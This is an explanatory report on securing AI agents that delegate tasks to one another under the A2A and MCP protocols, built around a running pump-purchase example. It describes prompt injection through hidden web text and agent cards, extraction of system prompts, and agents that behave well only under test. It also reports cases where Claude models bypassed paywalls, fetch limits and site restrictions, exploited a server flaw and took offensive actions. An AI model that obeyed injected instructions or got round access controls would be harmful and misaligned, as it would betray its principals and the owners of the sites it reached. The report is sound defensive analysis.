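# Security of remote AI agents that carry out delegated tasks

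## How one agent hands a task to another over a network

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which steps to take and which tools to call. A user gives it a goal in ordinary words, and it looks things up, runs code, sends messages and tries something else when a step fails. Since 2025, a shared standard has let agents pass work to one another over a network, so an agent at one company can ask an agent at another to do a job and wait for the result. Securing remote agents means making this exchange safe. The company that hands over the job did not build the agent that does it and cannot look inside it, yet it usually has to supply data and sometimes permission to act.

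Suppose a manufacturer wants to buy pumps from a supplier it has never dealt with. Its purchasing agent does not investigate companies, so it asks a vetting agent run by a due-diligence company whether the supplier is safe to buy from. The vetting agent then asks a records agent, run by another company, to search public registers for the supplier's owners and unpaid debts. In the first exchange, the purchasing agent is the client agent, the one that hands a task to another. The vetting agent is a remote agent, which accepts a task from a client over a network and returns a result. In the second exchange, the vetting agent is the client. The three agents form a delegation chain with two hops. The manufacturer is the principal, the party on whose authority the purchasing agent acts.

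A tool server is simpler than a remote agent. It offers named functions with fixed inputs for agents to call. For example, a company register might offer a function that takes a registration number and returns the company's status and founding date. A programmer can specify the input and the format of the output in advance. By contrast, the vetting agent has to interpret a question such as "Is this supplier safe to buy from?", choose where to look and decide when it has seen enough. It is also non-deterministic, meaning that the same request can produce different actions or answers.

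### The two protocols

Agents reach tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *A2ABREAK*, a security analysis of agent-to-agent delegation, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) explain that MCP reduces the number of connections developers have to build. Without a standard, connecting N AI applications to M tools takes N × M custom connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool needs one adapter, for a total of N + M, so ten applications and twenty tools need 30 adapters instead of 200 connectors. An MCP server can offer tools (functions to run), resources (data to read) and prompts (reusable templates), which the application can list when it connects.

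The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, use a restaurant to show how it differs from the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The manager's agent reads the stock system through MCP, then uses A2A to ask a supplier's agent to source an ingredient. The supplier's agent may offer a substitute if the item has run out. They write that the application calling an MCP tool controls the connection and the security boundary around it, whereas a remote agent decides how to complete the work.

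Lotfi and colleagues draw a sharper contrast, describing MCP servers as subordinates under the calling application's full control and A2A agents as autonomous peers. This slightly overstates the difference, since another company can also run a tool server and keep its code private. Jones and Blount place the boundary in the interaction rather than the software, which seems right. One system can expose both interfaces, and a remote agent's skill that takes a simple request and returns a simple answer could also be an MCP tool.

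Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it early the next year. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. In August, IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A. On 9 December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Block and others launched the Agentic AI Foundation within the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic donated MCP to it. The first stable A2A specification, v1.0, was frozen on 12 March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, according to the foundation's announcement and Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

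Version 1.0 broke every program that read the earlier 0.3 format. Ghumare warns that almost all the field-level details in the 2025 guides, including an early one of Ghumare's own, are now wrong. Security findings from 2025 that rest on such details may also be out of date.

The adoption figures for A2A come mostly from the protocol's sponsors. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported in April that supporters had grown from just over 50 to more than 150 in a year, with production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), published the same month, gives the number as "over 100 technology companies", so the definition of a supporter is evidently loose. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all built A2A into their cloud platforms. The deployments described in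 the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) are more telling. Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its phone operating system, and the agents inside individual apps, and Tencent is connecting WeChat to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers in the same way. These companies are delegating tasks to each other's agents at scale, but they are partners who know each other. None of the figures measures how often an agent hands work to a stranger's agent, as the purchasing agent does.

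### A delegation in six stages

Lotfi and colleagues divide an A2A delegation into discovery, authentication, initiation, execution, interruption and termination. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives the rules for each stage, using MUST for requirements, SHOULD for recommendations and MAY for options. Much of its security advice is only recommended or optional.

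Discovery begins with the agent card, a file that lists a remote agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. The purchasing agent can fetch the card from a fixed path on the due-diligence company's web domain, find it in a catalogue, or already have the address in its configuration. The remote agent's operator writes the entry for each skill, which consists of a name, a description, tags and sometimes example requests. No standard vocabulary defines what "supplier vetting" includes, so, as Ghumare notes, matching a task to an agent requires either a call to a language model or a routing table that the client's developers write.

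An operator can choose to sign the card. It leaves out the signature field, puts the rest into a canonical form (keys in a fixed order, no stray spaces) so that every computer produces the same bytes, and signs those bytes with a private key. The client rebuilds the same bytes and checks the signature against the operator's public key. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key's owner signed it. It does not show that the manufacturer should do business with that owner or that the card's claims are true.

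The purchasing agent reads from the card which kind of credential the vetting agent accepts. This may be an API key (a secret string that identifies the caller), a token under OAuth 2.0 (a common web standard for granting limited access), or a certificate. The protocol does not issue credentials, so the two companies arrange them beforehand, perhaps when they sign a contract. The purchasing agent then attaches the credential to every request. The vetting agent MUST check it each time, and the purchasing agent SHOULD check the vetting agent's web certificate, much as a browser does. Each remote agent's own policy determines what a client may do once it has logged in. These checks cover only a single hop. When the vetting agent contacts the records agent, it logs in as itself, and the protocol does not pass along the manufacturer's identity.

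During initiation, one agent sends another a message made up of one or more parts, each of which can hold text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. The purchasing agent might send a sentence asking for a report on the supplier's ownership, debts and legal disputes, and attach the questionnaire that the supplier filled in. The vetting agent can answer a simple request with a single message. For anything longer, it opens a task, gives it an identifier and reports the task's state from then on. It may also group several tasks under one context identifier and keep a memory across them, so that a question about a second pump maker next week can build on this exchange.

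The purchasing agent cannot see the vetting agent carry out the task. While the task's state is "working", the purchasing agent can check on it at intervals, hold a connection open for live updates, or register a web address to which the vetting agent posts updates. The specification is inconsistent about whether the opening call itself should wait. Its description of the operation requires an immediate reply, but its configuration rules make waiting the default. Ghumare treats waiting as the default and suspects it causes many timeouts on long jobs. The purchasing agent can request cancellation at any point, but the request is not guaranteed to succeed.

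Meanwhile, the vetting agent is now acting as a client. It fetches the records agent's card, logs in and opens a second task with a separate identifier. No rule requires it to tell the purchasing agent about the second task or the third company.

Interruption covers two states. "Input required" means the remote agent needs more information. In the specification's example, a client asks an agent to book a flight, and the agent asks where from and where to. "Authorization required" means the agent needs a credential or human approval to continue. For example, if the records agent reaches a paid register for which it has no login, it pauses its task and explains why. The vetting agent can supply the login, negotiate, refuse, or pause its own task and pass the request back up the delegation chain to the purchasing agent, which can pass it to a person.

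The credential SHOULD then go directly to the agent that asked for it, over a separate secure channel, because if it travelled back through the chain, every agent on the route could read it. Ghumare adds that the pause does not by itself authorize anything, and that a credential supplied for one interruption does not apply to later messages in the same task. A task can pause and resume any number of times.

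A task ends when it is completed, failed, canceled or rejected, where "rejected" means that the remote agent declined the work. The result arrives as one or more artifacts, A2A's term for outputs. In this example, they are a report on the supplier and perhaps a table of its directors. A task that has ended accepts no more messages, so a follow-up question needs a new task. The vetting agent itself sets the state to "completed", so the purchasing agent can't tell from the state whether the report is thorough or invented.

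### What each side sees

A2A's designers made this opacity a principle called opaque execution, which means that agents can work together without having to share "their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Lotfi and colleagues say it lets rival vendors collaborate and protects their intellectual property. A due-diligence company, for example, would be unlikely to join if every client could copy its methods.

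The purchasing agent sees a card, a task identifier, a series of states, any status messages the vetting agent chooses to send, and the final artifacts. It does not see which model the vetting agent runs on, what that model read, which tools it called, or where the manufacturer's questionnaire went. The vetting agent also decides which messages the task history keeps, so the purchasing agent only partly controls the record of their conversation.

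The vetting agent receives the credential, the request and everything attached to it, and may store all of that for later tasks. It cannot see the purchasing agent's reasoning or what the manufacturer will do with the report. The records agent receives only the vetting agent's request for a search on a certain company. Each agent controls how much information about the manufacturer's plans it passes down the chain, and agents have to send back very little evidence of how they did the work. Lotfi and colleagues went on to find eleven weaknesses in the specification that an attacker could exploit without breaking any of its rules.

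### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as instructions. It is possible because a language model receives both data and instructions as text and has no reliable way to tell them apart. The pump supplier could add white text on a white background to its website, telling any AI system that reads the page to rate the company as low risk. The vetting agent may obey that text when it opens the page to gather evidence. Agent cards can also be used for prompt injection, before any task exists. Ghumare cites the security company Palo Alto Networks on cards whose descriptions and example requests carry hidden instructions into the client agent's prompt.

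A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. In the pump purchase, suppose the manufacturer lets the vetting agent read its folder of competing bids for comparison, but the supplier may not see that folder. If the supplier's questionnaire leads the agent to quote the lowest rival price in a follow-up question, the supplier learns that price even though every login and permission check has passed. Prompt injection can cause this, but so can an ordinary request, whenever the agent that receives it has broader rights than the sender and does not check on whose behalf it is using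 them.

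## What changes when the executor is an agent instead of a tool

Developers often use the word "non-deterministic" to distinguish agents from tools, but it is too coarse for security work because it covers four properties that can occur separately and that weaken different safeguards. A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* draws the same contrast between tools, which have structured inputs and predictable behaviour, and agents, which can be "emergent and less predictable".

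The vetting agent has all four properties. Its output varies, so two identical requests about the pump supplier can produce different risk ratings. It chooses its own steps, since nobody told it which registers to search or whether to involve the records agent. It takes instructions in natural language, which can reach it through the request, the supplier's questionnaire or any web page it opens. The manufacturer cannot see its internals.

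Other programs have only some of these four properties, or none. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) distinguishes agents from predefined workflows, which execute fixed steps. A workflow that calls a language model at one of those steps has varying output but almost no discretion. A company-register function that runs on the manufacturer's own computer can lack all four properties.

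### Four safeguards for a fixed function

If the manufacturer runs such a function, its security staff can test the function before they approve it, pin its code, check its inputs, and replay any suspicious-looking call.

Pinning relies on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any byte of the file changes. The staff review the code once, record its hash, and let the program run only while the hash matches. They have no file to hash for the vetting agent, because the due-diligence company keeps the code, the model and the prompts. They can hash the agent card or check its signature, but the operator can replace the model without changing the card. The Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to treat the card itself as untrusted input, since its text goes into the client's model. Even if the operator shared everything, a hash of the whole agent would not be useful,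 because the agent's memory changes with each task. Wibowo and Polyzos recommend treating every memory store as a trust boundary, with access controls and checks on what the agent retrieves.

Input checks rely on a schema, a machine-readable description of what a valid input looks like. Tyk's *Agent protocols*, a software vendor's guide, explains that MCP tools declare a schema for their inputs and can declare another for their outputs. A validator can therefore reject a registration number that contains a sentence. An A2A skill has no input schema. Google Cloud lists only an identifier, descriptive fields, and input and output modes, which are media types such as plain text, and its *Package lf.a2a.v1* calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". A validator can confirm that the purchasing agent sent text and a PDF, but it can't tell a legitimate questionnaire from one containing a sentence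 aimed at the model.

The two companies could agree on a stricter format, which would help where it fits, because a field that accepts only a number cannot carry an instruction. But the vetting agent is useful because it reads free text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined four open-source agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared model context. The security rules in an agent's instruction files are also in that context, and later text can override them. These agents run on a user's own machine, but a remote agent built the same way would have the same weakness, and its clients would have no way to find out.

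If the staff doubt a result from the register function, they can call it again with the same number. If the founding date differs, either the data or the program has changed. When the vetting agent gives a different rating the second time, the staff learn much less, because an honest agent's ratings also vary and a dishonest agent can pass off a false rating as normal variation. Repeating a task may also repeat its side effects, such as buying a register extract twice. Clients can instead use redundancy or proofs of computation, which have their own drawbacks.

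Testing before approval works for a traditional tool because reviewers can list everything it does. They cannot do so for an agent, as Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, which deals with software for breaking into computer systems. Written instructions do not solve this problem. An agent's "skill" file explains how to reach some goal, and Pirch and colleagues say it is a common misconception that the file specifies a workflow. The same file can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task. Even if an agent always acted the same way in the same situation, reviewers could not list all its actions in advance, because it may later have to use a new supplier's website that no tester has seen.

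### Where the variation comes from

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, sort the sources of variation by the layer at which they enter. The innermost is sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Hydari and Iqbal use a toy customer-support agent that chooses among four actions: looking up the order (score 2.5), escalating the case (1.35), asking a question (1.0) and denying the request (−1.0). The probabilities depend on these scores and on the temperature, T, which the operator sets. At T = 1, the agent looks up the order with probability 63.7%, escalates the case with 20.2%, asks a question with 14.2% and denies the request with 1.9%. At T = 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 86.9%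 and the probability of denying the request falls to 0.1%. The agent picks an action using a pseudo-random number generator, so an operator who saves the generator's state and holds everything else fixed can reproduce the choice.

In a chatbot, sampling an unlikely token mostly changes the wording of the reply. An agent acts on its text and adds the result to the context for its next step, so one unlikely token can change what it does for the rest of the run.

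A model can answer the same prompt differently each time even at temperature zero, the setting at which it always chooses the token with the highest score. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a model with public weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

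The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the order of addition depends partly on the size of the batch, which varies with how busy the server is. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores at different times, and when two tokens nearly tie, this can change which one scores higher.

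Thinking Machines attributes the variation in outputs to batch size, which changes the order in which the routines add numbers. It rejects the popular explanation that the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, because the computation gives exactly the same result whenever the whole batch is the same. When the company rewrote the routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the company had made little effort to optimise the code.

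Besides other customers' requests, caching and hardware can introduce numerical differences that change a model's answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent every request alone so that batches could not vary. With caching off, the answers repeated token for token, but they diverged when the server reused stored work from an earlier request with the same opening. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of GPUs also change answers. The effect is worse in models that reason at length, where an early rounding difference can grow into a different chain of thought.

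Moving a model to other machines or software can matter more than any of this. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when only the software that ran the model changed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open-weight models have performed differently across providers. If the due-diligence company moves to a cheaper host, the manufacturer may in effect get a different vetting agent, even though the model's name and weights are the same, and a new model version changes the agent even more.

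The remaining sources of variation are outside the model. The vetting agent may remember last week's task, retrieve other documents, or find that the supplier has edited its website. Hydari and Iqbal point out that such a run does not repeat the earlier model call, because the model receives a different context. A faithful replay would need the saved context, the agent's memory at the time, and a recording of every tool's reply, as well as the same model on the same serving software. Only the operator can collect all of that, while the purchasing agent can only resend its message.

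### How much the actions vary

Agents can word their answers differently from run to run while behaving similarly. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, 1,140 runs in all. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, and the arguments passed to the tools scored 0.69. The final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time.

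Ambiguous requests lowered the argument score to 0.52, from 0.72 on well-specified tasks, a larger effect than the choice of model. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) likewise treats ambiguity as a cause of unreliability separate from randomness and changes of plan. A client can at least reduce ambiguity by requesting a supplier's owners, unpaid debts and lawsuits since 2020 instead of asking, "Is this supplier safe to buy from?"

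Yagubyan found that variation in the tools an agent chose predicted failure. In the more consistent half of the conditions, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the less consistent half. The exact figures will not carry over to current agents, because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and ran at a temperature of 1, but the pattern is still a problem for clients of remote agents. Yagubyan suggests comparing an agent's first two tool calls with a reference run, since 60% of divergences begin there. A client cannot do this under opaque execution, because it sees the final text but no tool calls. The final text varied most, and Yagubyan does not consider it a signal of reliability.

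Variation in arguments did not predict failure in these tasks, and Yagubyan calls it benign. That seems too optimistic for security, because changing one argument can e-mail a report to the supplier instead of the manufacturer.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general research tasks and simulated customer service. The researchers ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero wherever the provider allowed it. Accuracy rose over those two years, but consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Many also did worse when the researchers reworded the request.

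Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. No successes also give 1, so an agent that leaks the manufacturer's questionnaire every time is perfectly consistent by this measure. They warn that a consistent agent can still pursue goals its user does not share.

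### What 300 clean trials establish

When an agent's behavior varies between runs, the manufacturer can only run many trials and count the failures. Suppose it sends the vetting agent 300 requests about companies it already knows well and sees no serious failure. If the trials are independent and the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n when p is small (the "rule of three"), which gives about 1% for 300 trials.

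A perfect score on 300 trials is compatible with one serious failure in every hundred tasks. A single failure among the 300 raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a failure.

Delegation chains compound the risk. If each of five hops fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chain fails 1 − 0.99⁵ of the time, or about 4.9%. That figure would be pessimistic if the manufacturer had tested all five agents separately, 300 times each, and seen no failures, because agents with a 1% failure rate would have only about a 3 in 10 million chance of passing all 1,500 trials. The 95% upper bound on the whole chain's failure rate would still be about 1%. But the manufacturer can run these tests only if it knows which agents are in the chain, and the vetting agent does not have to mention the records agent.

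It is also doubtful that the agents fail independently. Agents built on the same model may fail on the same inputs, which would make the chain's overall failure rate lower than 4.9% but would also let one hidden instruction pass through every hop.

The bound also applies only to requests like those in the trials. An attacker looks for an unusual request that works, and can often try again. By the same arithmetic, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts.

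The bound also fails for an agent that recognises a test. Clean trials limit its failure rate under test, q, and the manufacturer then assumes that its failure rate in real work, r, is the same. If the agent or its operator can tell tests from real work, q can be zero while r takes any value. With q at zero, the agent will pass 300 trials whether or not it is safe, and 30,000 trials would add no evidence. Tests can be easy to recognise, since a new client that asks about 300 well-documented companies in one afternoon and buys from none of them looks like a tester. The operator may mean no harm, because a company might reasonably give prospective customers its best model and regular customers a cheaper one.

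The bound also stops applying if the agent changes after approval, because the trials tested a different agent. The change may be a new model, an edited prompt, or false information that a supplier has since planted in the agent's memory. Rabanser and colleagues, whose study deliberately excludes attacks, call for repeated evaluation over time because reliability can degrade unnoticed as conditions drift away from those of the test. Repeating the tests at unannounced times, with requests that resemble ordinary work, would reduce both problems without removing either.

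### Repeatable agents and changeable tools

An agent can still be hijacked even if its model is repeatable. Suppose the due-diligence company adopts the Thinking Machines routines, sets the temperature to zero and freezes the agent's memory. The white text on the supplier's website can still hijack the vetting agent, because the hijacking comes from the shared context that Pirch and colleagues describe, not from randomness. If the attack works once, it now works every time the agent reads the same page in the same context. An attacker with access to the same setup could rehearse until the wording succeeded and then rely on it. Defenders could also reproduce the failure and check their fix.

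The weaknesses in A2A don't depend on chance either. Lotfi and colleagues found eleven of them by reasoning over a model of the protocol with 37 states and 76 transitions. In one, a remote agent advertises skills it does not have, collects confidential data along with the task and returns an invented result. Even a fully predictable agent could do this with every optional safeguard switched on, because its operator writes every field that describes a skill and the protocol has no mechanism for checking them.

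Happe and colleagues give examples from older security software that support the same point. A fuzzer feeds a program many unusual, often random, inputs to see what breaks. Nobody can predict what it will find, yet it is fairly safe to use because its output is a list of findings that does nothing by itself. Nessus, a scanner that looks for known flaws in a network, is mostly deterministic, but in a power plant it could cause a catastrophe by disrupting fragile equipment. In both cases, the possible harm depends on what the program can reach and how its targets respond.

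Tools are also less fixed than the comparison with a local function suggests. When another company hosts a tool server, the manufacturer cannot pin its code, and the host can change the program without changing the published schema. The tool may also contain a language model. A function called "summarise document" can have a correct schema with one text field and still produce varying output and follow instructions inside the document. As Ghumare notes, the same server often offers both MCP and A2A. Security staff who ask only which protocol a service uses will approve some risky tools.

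Tools and agents differ in degree. A tool can lack all four properties, and its user can sometimes verify this by reading the code and running it locally. A remote agent normally has all four, and A2A makes one of them, hidden internals, a design principle. The combination matters because each property removes a way to cope with the others. A client could tolerate an agent's discretion if it could watch the steps, or hidden internals if it could replay the task. Happe and colleagues similarly argue that when a security tool becomes unpredictable in one respect, limits elsewhere can compensate, but not when its decisions, impact and users all become hard to bound at once.

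Varying output is the least dangerous of the four changes by itself. It mostly makes attacks enabled by the other three harder to distinguish from normal variation, and it means that a failed attack may succeed when repeated. Openness to language lets attackers in, discretion determines how much they can do with the agent's authority, and hidden internals keep the client from noticing.

| Property | Safeguard it weakens most | Attack surface it creates | When a tool server has it too |
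|---|---|---|---|
| Varying output | Replaying a call | Tampering passes for ordinary variation; attackers retry until an attack works | It returns live data or contains a model |
| Discretion over steps | Testing before approval | Attackers steer the agent to tools, sources or subcontractors that nobody reviewed | A model inside it chooses the steps |
| Openness to instructions in natural language | Validating inputs against a schema | Prompt injection through requests, attachments, web pages and other agents' replies | A model inside it reads free text |
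| Hidden internals | Pinning code by hash | The operator swaps the model, keeps the data or passes the task on unseen | Another company hosts it |

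## Stating who might attack and what they can do

A threat model is a written statement of what a system has to protect, against whom, and under what assumptions. Without one, calling the vetting agent secure means little, because an agent can be protected from eavesdroppers but not from the company that runs it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) explains that the threat model determines which protections matter, which defences to choose, and what anyone can later claim about how well they work.

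A threat model for a delegation needs six entries. The first is the assets, which are the things worth protecting. Security engineers usually sort harm to them into loss of confidentiality (someone reads what they should not), integrity (someone falsifies data or an answer) and availability (the service stops, or becomes too slow or expensive). The next four entries describe the adversary: its position in the exchange, such as client or subcontractor, its knowledge (what it can see from that position), its powers and its goals. The last entry is the assumptions the writer makes, such as that nobody has stolen the manufacturer's keys. Assumptions need the most care, because the model's conclusions no longer hold once an attacker breaks one of them.

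Each company in the pump purchase needs its own threat model, because the manufacturer and the vetting company each have to treat the other as a possible attacker. The examples below mostly take the manufacturer's point of view.

### Positions an attacker can hold

A remote agent that is hostile from the start passes every login check because its login is genuine. It receives the request, the attachments and any credentials, and it writes the answer. Its best attacks need no technical skill. It can sell a competitor the supplier's questionnaire, which alone reveals that the manufacturer is about to buy pumps, or take a bribe from the supplier to report no problems.

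An honest agent that is compromised later has the same powers as one that was malicious from the start, and its good record makes it harder to suspect. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that pass work along a chain, treats both cases as one attacker and gives prompt injection as an example of how a harmless agent can become malicious. Clients benefit from distinguishing the two because they last for different lengths of time. White text on the supplier's website may control the vetting agent for a single task. A false entry in the agent's memory can affect every later task that retrieves it, and a stolen signing key works until someone notices the theft and revokes the key.

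Another of the vetting agent's clients may also be hostile. A rival of the manufacturer could hire the same agent to find out who else has been asking about pump makers. Laws and colleagues list several ways for one agent to extract secrets from another, such as asking it to repeat fragments of its stored memory or to reveal its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). A client can do this with valid credentials and correct messages. Lotfi and colleagues found a weakness that lets a client enter another client's conversation by supplying that conversation's context identifier.

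An intermediary is a remote agent to one party and a client to the next, as the vetting agent is when it hires the records agent. In the model Laws and colleagues use, an intermediary sees the user's original task and all the work done up to its step, but no messages between other agents. It can rewrite the task so that later agents do honest work on the wrong question. It can consistently pass the job to the least capable agent available, which wastes time and money but leaves the answer largely intact. It can also tell an honest agent to give the false answer, so that suspicion falls on that agent instead.

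Some attackers never take part in the delegation. Whoever runs a catalogue of agents can list a false card first or leave an honest agent out. Someone with no control over the catalogue can publish a forged card at a domain name that looks like the vetting company's. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists this threat first. It also warns of Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many parties by publishing a large number of fake cards.

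Other outsiders control the data that a remote agent reads. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) describes how a malicious web page can redirect control from one agent to another until the attacker's code runs on the user's own machine. In the pump purchase, the supplier writes both the questionnaire and the website that the vetting agent will read. It wants the sale, knows that someone will check it, and needs no account with anyone. It is therefore probably the most likely attacker, though a threat model that lists only the agents in the chain would leave it out.

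### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its task when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of such cases, all involving the company's Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, but it has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

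The same thing could happen in the pump purchase. Suppose the vetting agent needs a debt record that is behind a paywall. It should pause the task and ask for authorization, but it bypasses the paywall and continues. The register's owner loses the fee and might blame the manufacturer, so a list of assets that covers only the manufacturer's own data would miss this harm. Logins and signatures wouldn't prevent it, since the right agent is working for the right client.

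A monitor that looks for signs of bad intent could miss it too. Anthropic had earlier reported more serious incidents, in which Claude took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. It found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents, and kept trying to solve the exercises it had been given. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. Anthropic believes this is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. All of these cases come from one developer's testing and internal use, so they are good evidence that agents do this but weak evidence of how often a client of a remote agent should expect it.

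A chain of agents can go wrong even when every agent stays within its task. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles. The model could answer about 96% of factual questions from the text at the start, but fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite. A chain of business reports should lose less, because the model is old and each rewrite changed the style, for instance to suit teenagers or to sound humorous. Confidential information can leak in a similar way. If one agent summarises a private file for another that has no right to read it, the summary may be enough to reconstruct the file's contents.

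Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that a threat model should record whether harmful intent comes from a person's instructions, the agent's learned behaviour, or a mixture in which a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. The damage can look the same in all three cases, but the remedy differs. Access controls can stop a malicious user, but not an agent that already has access and has learned to treat a paywall as an obstacle to get around.

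### Three attackers in formal analysis

To prove anything about a protocol's security, researchers have to define the attacker exactly. The classical definition comes from Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, who in 1983 described an attacker with full control of the network. This attacker can read, block, alter and replay any message and send its own, but it cannot break encryption or forge a signature without the key. Programs such as ProVerif automatically search for attacks that such an attacker could carry out. For the pump purchase, this analysis could show that no eavesdropper learns the questionnaire's contents, or that a report comes from the holder of the vetting company's key.

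The classical attacker may also be a legitimate user of the network, so the model allows for dishonest participants. But it represents a report as a symbol that somebody encrypted and signed, and does not cover whether the report is true or what the vetting company does with the questionnaire afterwards.

Lotfi and colleagues did not use these programs, because they consider a different kind of attacker. Their compliant adversary has a valid login, knows the A2A specification completely and sends only messages that the specification allows. It can act as a client, a remote agent or an intermediary. Everyone, including the adversary, obeys every MUST and SHOULD and switches on every optional safeguard. This makes the adversary weaker than a real criminal, who would also break rules and exploit bugs, but it means that any successful attack must result from a fault in the protocol itself rather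 than careless programming.

This strictness limits the analysis in two ways. It covers states of the protocol, such as "working" or "authorization required", but not what a language model does after it reads a message, so it doesn't cover the supplier's white text. It also counts something as a vulnerability only when it violates a security goal stated in the specification, so it can't identify a missing protection that A2A's designers never made a goal.

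Laws and colleagues model the malicious agent as Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may misbehave in any way, including by changing its behaviour to suit the situation. The agent can send any message, refuse to act or stall, but it cannot forge other agents' messages or read the traffic between them. Laws and colleagues also assume that honest agents follow the protocol, the user is honest, messages between honest agents arrive unaltered, a trusted auditor examines the records, and the directory of public keys is correct. These assumptions rule out hostile clients, attackers on the network, and anyone who tampers with the directory.

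A defence that works against one of these attackers may do nothing against another. Suppose the vetting company keeps the questionnaire and sends back an invented report over a properly encrypted connection. This is not an attack in the classical analysis, but both the compliant adversary and the Byzantine agent can do it. If a criminal on the network replaces the report instead, only the classical analysis covers it, because Lotfi and colleagues assume that transport security works and Laws and colleagues assume reliable delivery.

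### Agents that work together

The largest gap in the two newer models is that neither covers attackers who collude. Lotfi and colleagues describe a single adversary in one role at a time. Laws and colleagues allow several malicious agents in the same system but assume that they cannot collude. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that when an attacker may control several machines, security researchers usually make the safe assumption that one powerful adversary controls all of them. In classical protocol analysis, for example, a single attacker normally holds the keys of every dishonest participant.

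The non-colluding assumption is hard to defend for remote agents, because running a second agent under another name costs very little. Suppose the manufacturer asks three vetting agents about the supplier and goes with the majority, and each agent has a 10% chance of being dishonest. If they are independent, the chance that at least two are dishonest is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. If one company secretly owns all three, it is still 10%, and the manufacturer has paid three times for no extra safety.

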